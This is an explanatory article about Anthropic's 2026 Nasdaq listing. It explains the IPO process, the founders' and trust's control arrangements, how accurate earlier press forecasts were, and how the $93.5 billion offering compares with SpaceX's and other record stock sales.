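# Anthropic's 2026 stock-market listing: the preparations, the comparison with SpaceX, and who controls the company

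## What happened, and what does a company do when it goes public?

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, under the symbol ANT. In August and September, the press had reported that the company was speeding up plans for a share sale that might overtake SpaceX's, held earlier that year, as the largest ever. The sale closed on November 20, and Anthropic (2026) announced that day that it had raised about $93.5 billion. A separate sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion. The buyers' shares carry one vote each but give them little control, because a trust picks most of the board and the founders hold a single share that outvotes everyone else on most other questions. After a close reading of the company's filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its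 S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust.

Seven co-founders started Anthropic in 2021, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Two of them run it, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Its stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash on hand when the company filed to go public, and roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power. Those commitments largely explain why it would want more cash.

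### From a private draft to the first trade

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before it, the shares belong to founders, employees and investors who bought them privately, and the public cannot buy them on an exchange. Under US law, a company must register any offer or sale of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless it qualifies for an exemption. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, companies typically register an IPO on Form S-1.

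A company can first submit a draft of the S-1 to the SEC in private, as Anthropic did on June 1, 2026. This lets it answer the regulator's questions and correct the draft before competitors and journalists see any of it. Anthropic's short notice mentioned only "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review, and left the price and the number of shares open (Anthropic, 2026). Congress created the private route in 2012 for smaller firms, which the law calls emerging growth companies, and the SEC opened it to every company in 2017, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Anthropic needed the 2017 rule. The limit for an emerging growth company is $1.235 billion in annual revenue, and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

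SEC staff then check the draft for statements that conflict with the agency's rules or accounting standards, and for important matters that the company has explained badly or left out. They send comments, and the company revises the draft. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and the company remains responsible for the accuracy of what it publishes. The SEC posts its correspondence with the company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

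The company must then publish its S-1, along with the earlier private drafts, at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 and began its presentations on November 10, so outsiders had the legal minimum of 15 days to read the document before the presentations started. Most of an S-1 consists of the prospectus, which investors use to decide whether to buy. It covers the business, the risks, the accounts, the plans for the money raised and the rights attached to each kind of share. The number of shares for sale and their price are usually missing at this stage. Anthropic (2026) had not decided either when it filed, and left both blank on the cover of the prospectus.

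The presentations to investors are called a roadshow. The company gives them with its underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the offering. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's offering. At the start of the roadshow, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each. The banks ask large investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, how many shares they would take and at what price, and record the answers in a list called the order book. If orders come in quickly, the company can raise the price, sell more shares, or do both. If they don't, it can cut the price or cancel the offering.

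The company and its banks want partly different things from the price. A higher price brings more money to both, since the banks usually earn a percentage of the sale. But the banks must sell the shares to repeat clients, who like a price low enough for the shares to rise on the first day. The banks recommend a price and the company decides. On November 18, Anthropic set the price at $83, five dollars above the top of the range, and enlarged the sale to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which allows the sale to go ahead but doesn't mean the SEC endorses it.

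Trading opened the next morning, and anyone with a brokerage account could then buy shares. Most individual investors get their first chance at this point, because banks tend to sell most of the shares at the offer price to institutions and wealthy clients. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the first trade was at $111.50. Anthropic received none of the extra $28.50 per share, because it had already sold its shares at $83. It probably couldn't have raised the full difference, about $28 billion across 980 million shares, by charging $111.50 in the offering. Few shares change hands at an opening price, and this one had fallen to $97.17 by the end of the day, so there probably wouldn't have been enough buyers for all the shares at $111.50.

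The offering is complete only at the closing, when the banks deliver the shares and the buyers' money reaches the sellers. Anthropic's closing came one day after the first trade.

By that time the banks had also used their over-allotment option, the right to buy extra shares from the company at the offer price, less their fee. Anthropic gave them 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, or 15% of the basic 980 million. Underwriters commonly sell more shares than the basic offering contains and use the option to cover the difference. If the market price rises, they buy the extra shares from the company. If it falls, they can cover the difference by buying shares on the exchange instead, which also supports the price a little. Anthropic's banks took all 147 million before the closing, which is why reported totals for the offering differ. Marketplace gave $81 billion on the first day of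 trading, for the basic 980 million shares, and the figure of $93.5 billion a day later includes the option.

Existing shareholders mostly have to wait to sell. In a lock-up agreement, they promise not to sell for a set time after the IPO, typically 180 days, so that too many old shares don't reach the new market at once. Anthropic chose a looser arrangement with many release dates. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a fund manager's column that draws on the prospectus, reports that employees, former employees, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. More shares become available for sale in batches from December 15 onwards. The columnist expects the growing supply to lower the price, but that depends on how many holders sell once they are allowed to.

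A listed company must publish accounts every quarter and a fuller report every year. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies choose half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, according to Deloitte's *SEC’s Small Business Capital Formation Advisory Committee Holds Meeting*.

### Money raised and what the company is worth

News reports of an IPO mix several dollar figures that measure different things. An invented bakery chain can illustrate the differences. Its owners hold 90 million shares. In its IPO, the chain creates and sells 10 million new shares, and an early investor sells 2 million existing ones, all at $10 each.

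The public pays $120 million for 12 million shares. The chain receives $100 million of that, for the new shares, and can spend it on ovens. The early investor keeps the other $20 million. There are now 100 million shares, since the investor's 2 million only changed hands, and at $10 each the chain is worth $1 billion. That value depends on the price and the number of all shares, including the 88 million that nobody sold, so a reader can't tell much about it from the $120 million the offering raised or the $100 million the chain received.

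The new shares reduce the old owners' percentage of the chain, which is called dilution. A founder with 9 million shares owned 10% of the chain before the IPO and owns 9% after it. The investor's sale dilutes nobody because it creates no new shares. If the shares trade at $15 the next morning, the chain's value rises to $1.5 billion, but its bank balance doesn't change.

Suppose the staff also hold options that will one day turn into another 20 million shares. Including those brings the total to 120 million shares, worth $1.2 billion at the offer price. This is the fully diluted value. Both $1 billion and $1.2 billion are correct, and it is seldom clear which one a headline is using.

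Almost all the shares sold in Anthropic's offering were new. Existing owners who sold in the IPO, called selling stockholders, supplied 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares, about 2%, and received just under $2 billion. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported beforehand, citing unnamed people familiar with the process, that the company was working on a plan to let existing owners take part. The number of shares they offered was the same at the end of the roadshow as at the start. When demand allowed a bigger sale, Anthropic supplied all 155 million additional shares and received the proceeds from them.

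The separate $26 billion also went to Anthropic. It came from a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers that is exempt from registration. The buyers included Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, and they paid the same $83 as the public.

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the value of the whole company at $1.5 trillion, which would take about 18 billion shares at that price. MarketWatch, working from the prospectus, counts only about 13.4 billion shares in existence after the two sales, worth $1.1 trillion. The larger figure must therefore include shares that Anthropic had not yet issued, as the bakery's $1.2 billion did. By MarketWatch's count, the public bought about 8.4% of the company. The rest stayed with the founders, employees and earlier investors, or went to the buyers in the private placement.

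### The public benefit corporation and the Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is its mission about advanced AI. To help keep this balance, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors and are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

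Founders of listed companies often keep control through a second class of shares with extra votes, and the SEC warns investors that this can leave public shareholders with little or no influence. Those shares are usually also a stake in the business, but at Anthropic neither the Trust's special share nor the founders' carries any right to the company's profits. Anthropic fairly describes this structure as "novel" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' share belongs to a company that the seven of them formed, and it carries 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells.

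## What was reported in August and September 2026, and how much of it came true?

The press was right that Anthropic's IPO would raise more than SpaceX's, but most reports had the date too early and the valuation too high. In August, investors expected the company to list in October at $2 trillion or more, but it listed in November at $1.5 trillion. The reports about extra votes for the founders and share sales by existing owners were nearly right.

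Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 privately on June 1 and published the registration statement on October 26, 21 weeks later. The roadshow began on November 10. The company set the price on November 18, the shares began trading on November 19, and the offering closed on November 20, less than four weeks after the public filing. The August and September reports all appeared before the public filing, when outsiders had no document to check them against.

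### The reports in order

By August, an October listing had been under discussion for months. Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026), published on March 27, cited people familiar with the matter, who also described early talks with Wall Street banks. On the day Anthropic filed its private draft, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gave the fall as the earliest time for a debut. When reporters wrote in August that the preparations were speeding up, the expected month was still October.

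The Financial Times published the first of the main August forecasts, an October listing at a value of $2 trillion. Edwards (2026) relayed it in *Anthropic reportedly plans a $2 trillion IPO in October*, a Fortune newsletter of August 13. The newspaper's sources said the company had not formally set the valuation. A day later, Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, identified those sources as a handful of Anthropic's backers and gave the target as $2 trillion or higher.

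On August 18 The Information reported that Anthropic was considering giving Dario Amodei and its other co-founders "super-voting" shares. Bloomberg soon reported the same from its own source, a person familiar with the matter. The shares would carry extra votes, giving the founders more control than their stakes alone would. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company.

That detail came from a Bloomberg article of August 20, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that preparations were speeding up, that Anthropic expected to match or beat the size of SpaceX's offering, and that it might file publicly as soon as the end of August. They gave no valuation and warned that the size and other details could still change. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had led recent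 investor briefings that avoided the subject of valuation.

The next day, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's bankers had told potential investors the company could seek to raise more than $100 billion, which could value it at $2 trillion. The newspaper cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, according to AFP's *Anthropic market debut could break SpaceX IPO record*, published on August 22. The Times expected a prospectus within weeks and thought the shares might list in the autumn.

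On August 27 The Information reported, citing people familiar with the process, that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO itself and was considering longer lock-ups than usual for them.

In September, the expected timetable slipped. On September 2, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) still reported that a public prospectus could come as soon as the following week. Two days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO launch shifts toward mid-October, sources say* (Wang, 2026) reported that people familiar with the matter no longer expected it before late September. They expected the roadshow to start in mid-October at the earliest and the listing to be complete days before the US midterm elections of November 3. In early September, bettors on prediction markets also favoured a listing by October 31.

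The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the right month. On September 18 it wrote that Anthropic had moved the offering from October to November, according to a summary on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网, *Anthropic推迟IPO至11月 考虑IPO前推新模型应战OpenAI*, 2026). The end-of-August filing date that Bloomberg had mentioned had passed almost three weeks earlier, and Anthropic did not file until more than five weeks later.

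### The forecasts against the result

| Subject | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public filing | Bloomberg, August 20: as soon as the end of August | October 26 | Too vague: gives only an earliest date |
| Listing date | Financial Times, via Edwards: October | First trade on November 19 | Wrong |
| Listing date | Reuters, by Wang: complete days before November 3 | Closed on November 20 | Wrong |
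| Listing date | Wall Street Journal, via 新浪网: November | First trade on November 19 | Right |
| Size | Bloomberg, August 20: equal to SpaceX's or larger | $93.5 billion, against $86.2 billion for SpaceX | Right |
| Size | New York Times, via AFP: possibly more than $100 billion | $93.5 billion | Too high, by about $6.5 billion |
| Valuation | Financial Times, via Gerut: $2 trillion or higher | $1.5 trillion at the offer price, fully diluted | Too high |
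| Founders' votes | The Information, August 18: extra voting power under consideration | One share with 50.1% of the general vote | Right about the aim |
| Sales by existing owners | The Information, August 27: a plan to allow some | They sold 23.6 million shares, about 2% of the offering | Right |
| Lock-ups | The Information, August 27: longer than usual, under consideration | Many release dates, the first on the opening day | Too vague: no length given |

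Bloomberg's forecast of the offering's size proved right, but it still looked wrong on November 10. Under the terms announced that day, Anthropic would have raised between $57.8 billion and $64.4 billion, or about $74 billion at the top of the price range with its over-allotment option. SpaceX had raised $75 billion before its own option. Anthropic passed SpaceX only because it later increased the price and size of the offering. Bloomberg's sources had probably described the company's hopes accurately in August, but the terms at the start of the roadshow did not yet reflect them.

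The same Bloomberg article also correctly predicted that a sale larger than SpaceX's would easily push the total raised in US IPOs in 2026 past the record of $195.2 billion, set in 2021. Companies had raised $160.6 billion by August 19, so Anthropic's basic offering of $81 billion was enough by itself to break the record.

The New York Times figure is harder to judge. Its sources spoke of money raised in the IPO, which fell short of $100 billion, but Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares in its private placement, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. The bankers' figure was too low if it covered all the stock they could place with investors around the listing, and slightly too high if it covered only the public offering. It's unclear from AFP's account which they meant, and they had said only that Anthropic "could" seek such a sum.

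The $2 trillion valuation was further off. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth a quarter less than that on a fully diluted basis, and about 45% less counting only the shares that existed after the two sales. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly raised the fully diluted value to about $2 trillion, but it fell to about $1.75 trillion by the end of that day. The valuation from Anthropic's backers was close to the value implied by the first trades, but well above the one at which the company could sell more than a billion shares.

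The three reports of the $2 trillion figure are not much stronger evidence than one. The Financial Times got it from Anthropic's backers, who own shares and gain from a high price. The New York Times reported it alongside the bankers' sales talk, and Wang attributed it to "some investors". None of these accounts indicates that Anthropic's management had set the figure, and the chief financial officer was avoiding the subject.

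The $2 trillion figure also led to confusion between a company's value and the money it raises. Edwards reasoned that an IPO at $2 trillion would be larger than SpaceX's and "therefore the largest public offering of stock ever". But SpaceX's $1.77 trillion was the value of the whole company, most of which it did not sell, while Bloomberg's forecast concerned the money raised. At the offer price, Anthropic raised more money than SpaceX but had a lower value.

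Most of the forecasts about timing used the phrase "as soon as", which makes them nearly impossible to refute. The filing on October 26 is consistent with "as soon as" the end of August, but readers will have taken the phrase to mean that the filing was near, and it came eight weeks after that date. Wang gave one open-ended date and one deadline. The roadshow did start no earlier than mid-October, as Reuters had written, but the more useful half of the forecast, that the listing would be complete before the elections, was wrong.

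Anthropic gave its founders one special share instead of the usual super-voting stock. The Information and Bloomberg correctly reported the purpose of the arrangement two months before the filing. Both wrote only that the company was considering the idea, so it may not have chosen the form yet.

The lock-up report is the least useful of the set because "longer than usual" is ambiguous. It could mean that holders must wait longer before they can sell any shares, or longer before they can sell all of them. Anthropic chose an early first release, but the final release could still be late.

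### Why the date moved, and why it mattered

In March, Bloomberg described Anthropic as racing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to the stock market. OpenAI submitted its own private draft shortly after Anthropic did. But by mid-August, Gerut reported that OpenAI was not expected to list before 2027, and Bloomberg also gave 2027 as the year. Anthropic could then delay its offering by a month and still list first.

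Analysts disagreed about how much it mattered to go first. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, which specialises in IPOs, told Gerut that the first of the two companies to file would set the benchmarks for the other. Marquez thought the order hardly mattered for Anthropic but mattered a lot for OpenAI, which would have to sell its shares while investors could look up the price of a close competitor. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, an investor in OpenAI, was more optimistic, saying that strong demand for Anthropic's shares would suggest similar demand for OpenAI's.

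Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* quoted an analyst who thought going first could help or hurt, since the second company can learn from the first one's difficulties. In the same article, Harrison Rolfes, who covers private companies at the data firm PitchBook, said Anthropic should ignore OpenAI's calendar and time its listing by how well its Claude models were doing and whether it had settled its dispute with the US government. In March the government had ended its contracts with Anthropic and labelled the company a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. AFP wrote that the dispute might put off some investors.

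The Wall Street Journal's account of the delay did involve OpenAI, though in a different way. OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, in September. According to the summary by 新浪网, some of Anthropic's advisers thought that a November offering would leave time to show investors the company's results for the third quarter, which ended on September 30. An October offering would have had to rely mainly on figures up to the end of June. Investors would then have had to guess how well Anthropic was selling against Astra, and they might have paid less for the shares because of that uncertainty.

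Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter figures to investors in mid-October. Revenue was $16.8 billion, at most 46% more than in the second quarter, when it had more than doubled to over $11.5 billion. That is still very fast growth for a company of this size, but it would have disappointed investors who expected the spring's pace to continue. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* concluded that the company was beginning to look as if it had waited too long to list, because slower growth would probably limit its valuation.

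The drop from $2 trillion in August to $1.5 trillion in November fits The Information's argument but doesn't prove it, because other AI companies' share prices had also fallen by then. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), published on November 6, named the slower growth and the falling shares as reasons why investors were contesting a $1.5 trillion valuation. It also reported doubts that the offering would happen in November. Four days later the roadshow began, and twelve days later Anthropic sold its shares above the top of the price range, at the valuation those investors had contested. An October offering might have caught a better market, but buyers would have had to accept older figures, and there is no good way to tell which effect would have been larger.

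Some of the delay may have had routine causes. Wang noted that companies often change their IPO schedules as they deal with market conditions, regulators and other preparations. Anthropic was still arranging a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan that a company can draw on and repay as it likes. In late August Bloomberg had reported a target of roughly $10 billion and said the final sum was likely to be higher. Analysts, including some at the lending banks, were to meet the company once the loan was in place. Companies usually leave a few weeks between those meetings and the public prospectus, but one of Reuters' sources expected a shorter gap for Anthropic because the analysts already knew it well. A delay in arranging the loan could therefore have pushed back the meetings, the prospectus and the listing.

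It is unknown how much of the time the SEC's review took. None of the September reports blamed the agency for the delay. The SEC's letters to Anthropic, once public, should show when it sent its comments and how quickly the company answered.

### Why Anthropic said so little

Anthropic declined to comment on these reports to Reuters and AFP, and the banks declined to comment to Reuters. One reason is the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new shares in the United States. It bars a company from offering shares to the general public before it has publicly filed a registration statement, and it defines an offer broadly. An interview in which a chief executive praises the company's prospects can count as an offer, even if nobody mentions a price. The rule is meant to make investors rely on a document for which the company is legally liable, instead of on publicity. If a company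 breaks the rule, the SEC may delay the offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

Rule 135 under the Act makes an exception for short notices, and Anthropic cited it in its announcement of June 1. The rule allows a company to say that it plans an offering and give a few basic facts, but the company must state that the notice is not an offer and must not name the banks. Anthropic named no banks and wrote that the offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors".

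The law only partly explains the silence. Rule 135 also lets a company announce the expected timing of an offering, its size, and the amount that existing owners will sell. Anthropic could have confirmed or corrected much of what the newspapers were reporting in August. But it had ordinary reasons not to, because its plans were still changing and a company that announces an October listing and then moves it to November is likely to be asked what went wrong.

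After the public filing, the law allows a company to publish somewhat more. In its notice of October 26, Anthropic named the exchange, the share symbol and the two banks that would supply the prospectus. Share sales still had to wait until the registration took effect. Anthropic could keep announcing new products throughout, since the rules allow a company's normal communication with its customers. On September 2, for example, Axios covered the release of new Claude models whose safeguards would interrupt users less often.

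The restrictions are much looser for large professional investors. Since 2019 the SEC has allowed any company to discuss a planned offering with them before it files, to find out whether there is enough interest. Rao's August briefings were of this kind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Aims for Largest-Ever IPO* (2026) recounts that Anthropic also gave would-be investors its preliminary second-quarter revenue, and that the figure was in the press by August 14. The third-quarter figures also reached reporters through investors, almost two weeks before the public filing.

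Many of the reports relied on unnamed people partly because the rules kept Anthropic from promoting the offering in public but let it brief many investors, bankers and analysts in private, and some of them talked to journalists. Many of these people had money at stake in how the public saw the offering. Until October 26, small investors had to rely on their second-hand accounts, while large investors had heard from the company directly.

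## Was it larger than SpaceX's offering?

Yes, Anthropic's IPO raised $93.5 billion, roughly $7.3 billion (8.5%) more than the figure of about $86.2 billion for SpaceX's. Anthropic's is the largest IPO on record, even after adjusting older ones for inflation. SpaceX still holds the record for the highest company value at IPO. It is less clear whether Anthropic also made the largest stock sale of any kind, because Alphabet and Meta both announced very large share sales in 2026.

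### SpaceX's figures

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, priced its offering on June 11, 2026. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.77 trillion, based on 13.08 billion shares. Trading began on June 12. The offering closed on June 15, and by then the banks had used their full over-allotment option to buy another 83.3 million shares.

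SpaceX's IPO had been over for about two months when the August reports on Anthropic appeared. SpaceX already held the record, and Anthropic would have had to raise more than the enlarged total of SpaceX's offering to break it.

Published accounts differ slightly on that total. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gave "gross proceeds" of about $85.7 billion, and Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) repeated the number ("greenshoe" means the over-allotment option). But 638,888,888 shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. The $550 million difference is probably the banks' fee, since SpaceQ's *SpaceX reports first earnings since going public* described the $85.7 billion as net proceeds, the money left after costs. The banks would earn nothing on the option shares, according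 to the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the whole fee would have come out of the first $75 billion. A fee of about 0.7% is low but believable for a sale of this size.

Anthropic's $93.5 billion is before fees, so the comparable SpaceX figure is $86.25 billion. Using $85.7 billion would make Anthropic's lead look about half a billion dollars bigger than it was.

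### Anthropic's total, step by step

All of Anthropic's shares went for $83, so the arithmetic is simple.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic offering | 980,000,000 | $81.3 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Over-allotment option | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Private placement | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic's offering was larger than SpaceX's. The basic offering was $81.3 billion for Anthropic and $75 billion for SpaceX. The final offerings, which included extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, were $93.5 billion and $86.25 billion. Anthropic's was 8.4% larger on both measures because each company's option covered exactly 15% more shares.

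The confusion on November 19 came from comparing Anthropic's basic sale with SpaceX's enlarged one. Anthropic had not yet announced that the banks had used their option, so its total stood at $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's basic sale but less than SpaceX's enlarged one. Marketplace compared the two basic sales and accurately called Anthropic's IPO the biggest ever. That comparison was fairer because SpaceX's larger figure included an option that Anthropic's did not.

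The next day's announcement confirmed that Anthropic's offering was larger than SpaceX's. The banks had taken the whole option, and about 40% of it would have been enough to raise the additional $4.9 billion Anthropic needed to pass SpaceX's final total.

The $26 billion private placement shouldn't count towards the IPO, since the public could not buy those shares. They belong to a separate class, Class N, which generally carries no vote. But the placement closed together with the IPO, so it makes sense to include it when measuring how much Anthropic raised from selling stock that week. Comparing the combined $119.5 billion with SpaceX's IPO would exaggerate the gap, because SpaceX announced no such placement when its own offering closed.

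Anthropic's lead is a little smaller if only the companies' own proceeds count. All the shares in SpaceX's offering came from the company, while existing owners sold some of the shares in Anthropic's. Anthropic says it received $91.6 billion from the IPO. That is about $5.3 billion more than SpaceX received, before fees in both cases.

### How the sale grew

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares, which would have raised $61 billion at $74, the middle of the original price range. The basic offering raised a third more. About $11.5 billion of the increase came from the 155 million additional shares, valued at $74, and the other $8.8 billion came from charging $83 instead of $74 for all 980 million.

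The extra shares mattered more for the record than the higher price. If Anthropic had increased the price to $83 but kept to 825 million shares, it would have raised about $79 billion, including a 15% option, well short of SpaceX's total. If it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $78, the top of the original range, it would have raised about $88 billion and still passed SpaceX, as it would have at any price above about $76.50.

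A company that offers more shares normally has to accept a lower price, because it must also attract less eager buyers. Anthropic raised both the number of shares and the price, which suggests that investors had ordered far more than 825 million shares at $78. Marketplace noted that some investors were nevertheless worried about volatility and a possible AI bubble. In a caption on its website from the day before trading began, it still expected the IPO only to "get close" to SpaceX's.

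Anthropic also had to register the additional shares, because a company may sell only registered shares. US Rule 462(b) allows a late addition through a short extra registration statement. Anthropic filed one on November 18, the day it set the price. It took effect immediately, so the company could increase the sale that evening without waiting for another SEC review.

SpaceX, by contrast, chose its price before the roadshow. Its June 3 prospectus already listed the $135 price and the 555,555,555 shares it later sold. Rick Meckler of Cherry Lane Investments told Reuters, in a report reprinted by The Daily Record, that he had never seen a company announce a price instead of working it out from investors' orders. SpaceX also reserved 30% of the shares for individual investors, an unusually high proportion.

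The 8.5% therefore doesn't measure how much more investors wanted Anthropic. SpaceX had fixed the size of its sale before it saw the orders, and it might have been able to sell more shares or charge more for them. Its value rose from $1.77 trillion at the offer price to $2.1 trillion by the end of its first day, a gain of almost a fifth, which is close to Anthropic's 17%. Investors would evidently have paid more than the offer price for at least some shares in both companies.

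### Earlier records

Before 2026, the largest IPO was Saudi Aramco's. The Saudi state oil company listed in Riyadh in December 2019. The Daily Record and Marketplace both say it raised $25.6 billion, while Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) gives $29.4 billion. The higher figure again includes the over-allotment option, which Aramco's banks used in January 2020. Aramco had taken the record from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which raised about $25 billion in New York in 2014, including its over-allotment option.

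| Company | Basic offering | With the option | With the option, in 2026 dollars | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion | $93.5 billion | 8.4% |
| SpaceX (2026) | $75.0 billion | $86.25 billion | $86.25 billion | 4.9% |
| Saudi Aramco (2019) | $25.6 billion | $29.4 billion | about $38 billion | 1.7% |
| Alibaba (2014) | $21.8 billion | $25.0 billion | about $35 billion | about 15% |

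Even in 2026 dollars, Anthropic raised more than Aramco and Alibaba combined. The Daily Record put Aramco's basic offering at $33.2 billion after inflation. The same adjustment brings Aramco's full $29.4 billion to about $38 billion. Alibaba's figure is a rough estimate made in a similar way.

Marketplace ranks the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix third, ahead of Aramco, for the $26.5 billion it raised on Nasdaq in July 2026. That ranking is doubtful for two reasons. SK Hynix shares had long traded in Seoul, so this was the company's first sale in the United States but not its first to the public. The ranking also uses Aramco's total without the option.

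An IPO's size depends on the company's value and the share of it sold, and the share sold, shown in the table's last column, accounts for much of the ranking. Aramco was worth $1.71 trillion at its offer price, but the Saudi government sold less than 2% of it. If the government had sold 8.4%, as Anthropic did, the offering would have raised more than $140 billion at the same price and would still hold the record. If Anthropic had sold only 4.9%, like SpaceX, it would have raised about $54 billion.

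These percentages count only shares that existed after each sale. On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic's falls to about 6%, which is still a larger percentage than SpaceX sold.

In November, Anthropic's offering broke SpaceX's record for money raised but not its record for company value, since Anthropic was worth at most $1.5 trillion at its offer price. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026), a notice from a law firm that worked on the offering, had called SpaceX's IPO the largest ever by both measures. After inflation, the record for company value belongs to Aramco, whose $1.71 trillion valuation equals about $2.21 trillion in 2026 dollars.

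### The largest IPO and the largest stock sale

A company that is already listed can also sell new shares, which is called a follow-on offering. Two such sales in 2026 had headline figures close to Anthropic's.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced the first in early June. The Next Web's *Alphabet just raised $85 billion for AI* called it the largest equity offering "of any kind, in any industry, ever". According to Capital Brief's *Alphabet scales up AI raising to USD85 billion*, the $84.75 billion consisted of $18 billion in ordinary shares, $16.75 billion in depositary shares, a $10 billion private placement with the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and a $40 billion at-the-market programme. Each depositary share represented a fraction of a preferred share that converts into ordinary shares.

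An at-the-market programme allows a company to sell new shares in ordinary trading at the current price, over months or years, but does not oblige it to sell any, and it can stop at any time. Alphabet had not sold that $40 billion of stock in June. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* also discounted $30 billion of it, because that part only changed how Alphabet pays the taxes due on its employees' share awards.

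Without the programme, Alphabet sold about $45 billion. Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings* gives a higher total, probably because it includes the banks' options on extra shares. With those options, the completed part comes to about $50 billion. The sale was a record for a US follow-on offering, but SpaceX sold far more stock less than two weeks later.

On October 26, the day Anthropic published its S-1, Meta announced a plan to raise up to $95 billion, but most of that total also depended on future sales. KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* reports that Meta planned to raise about $35 billion at once and up to $60 billion through an at-the-market programme. The programme would begin only after a new class of non-voting Meta shares had started trading, which the company expected in the first quarter of 2027. Meta had not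 settled the timing or terms.

The immediate part went ahead, and Meta (2026) announced the prices the same day. Meta had raised its offering of ordinary shares from $22.5 billion to $25 billion, alongside $12.5 billion of preferred stock, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026). The two sales total $37.5 billion.

Meta was also due to receive some of that money later, because it sold the ordinary shares through forward agreements. Under these agreements, banks can borrow existing shares and sell them to investors now, while the company delivers new shares and collects the cash later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) gave November 19, 2027 as the deadline for settling the agreements.

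Counting only stock that investors had bought, Anthropic's IPO was about twice the size of Alphabet's sale and two and a half times the size of Meta's. The private placement should also be counted, because Alphabet's total includes Berkshire Hathaway's purchase. That brings Anthropic's total to $119.5 billion.

The answer changes slightly if announced plans count in full. Meta's enlarged plan comes to $97.5 billion, which is more than Anthropic raised in its IPO but less than it raised with the placement included. If Meta sells the remaining $60 billion in 2027 or later, some journalists will probably call the total a new record. That total would come from many small sales at different prices, and it would not be an IPO record, because Meta has been listed since 2012.

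## What was Anthropic worth, and on what figures?

At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on its existing shares and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted. The fully diluted figure is the one to compare with the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was priced at 22 times its annualised revenue. To justify that price, it would need to keep growing very fast for several more years and earn better margins than it did in the third quarter.

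### From $965 billion to $1.5 trillion

Anthropic (2026) announced on May 28 that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H funding round at a valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new money. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists the two previous rounds, which valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $183 billion in September 2025.

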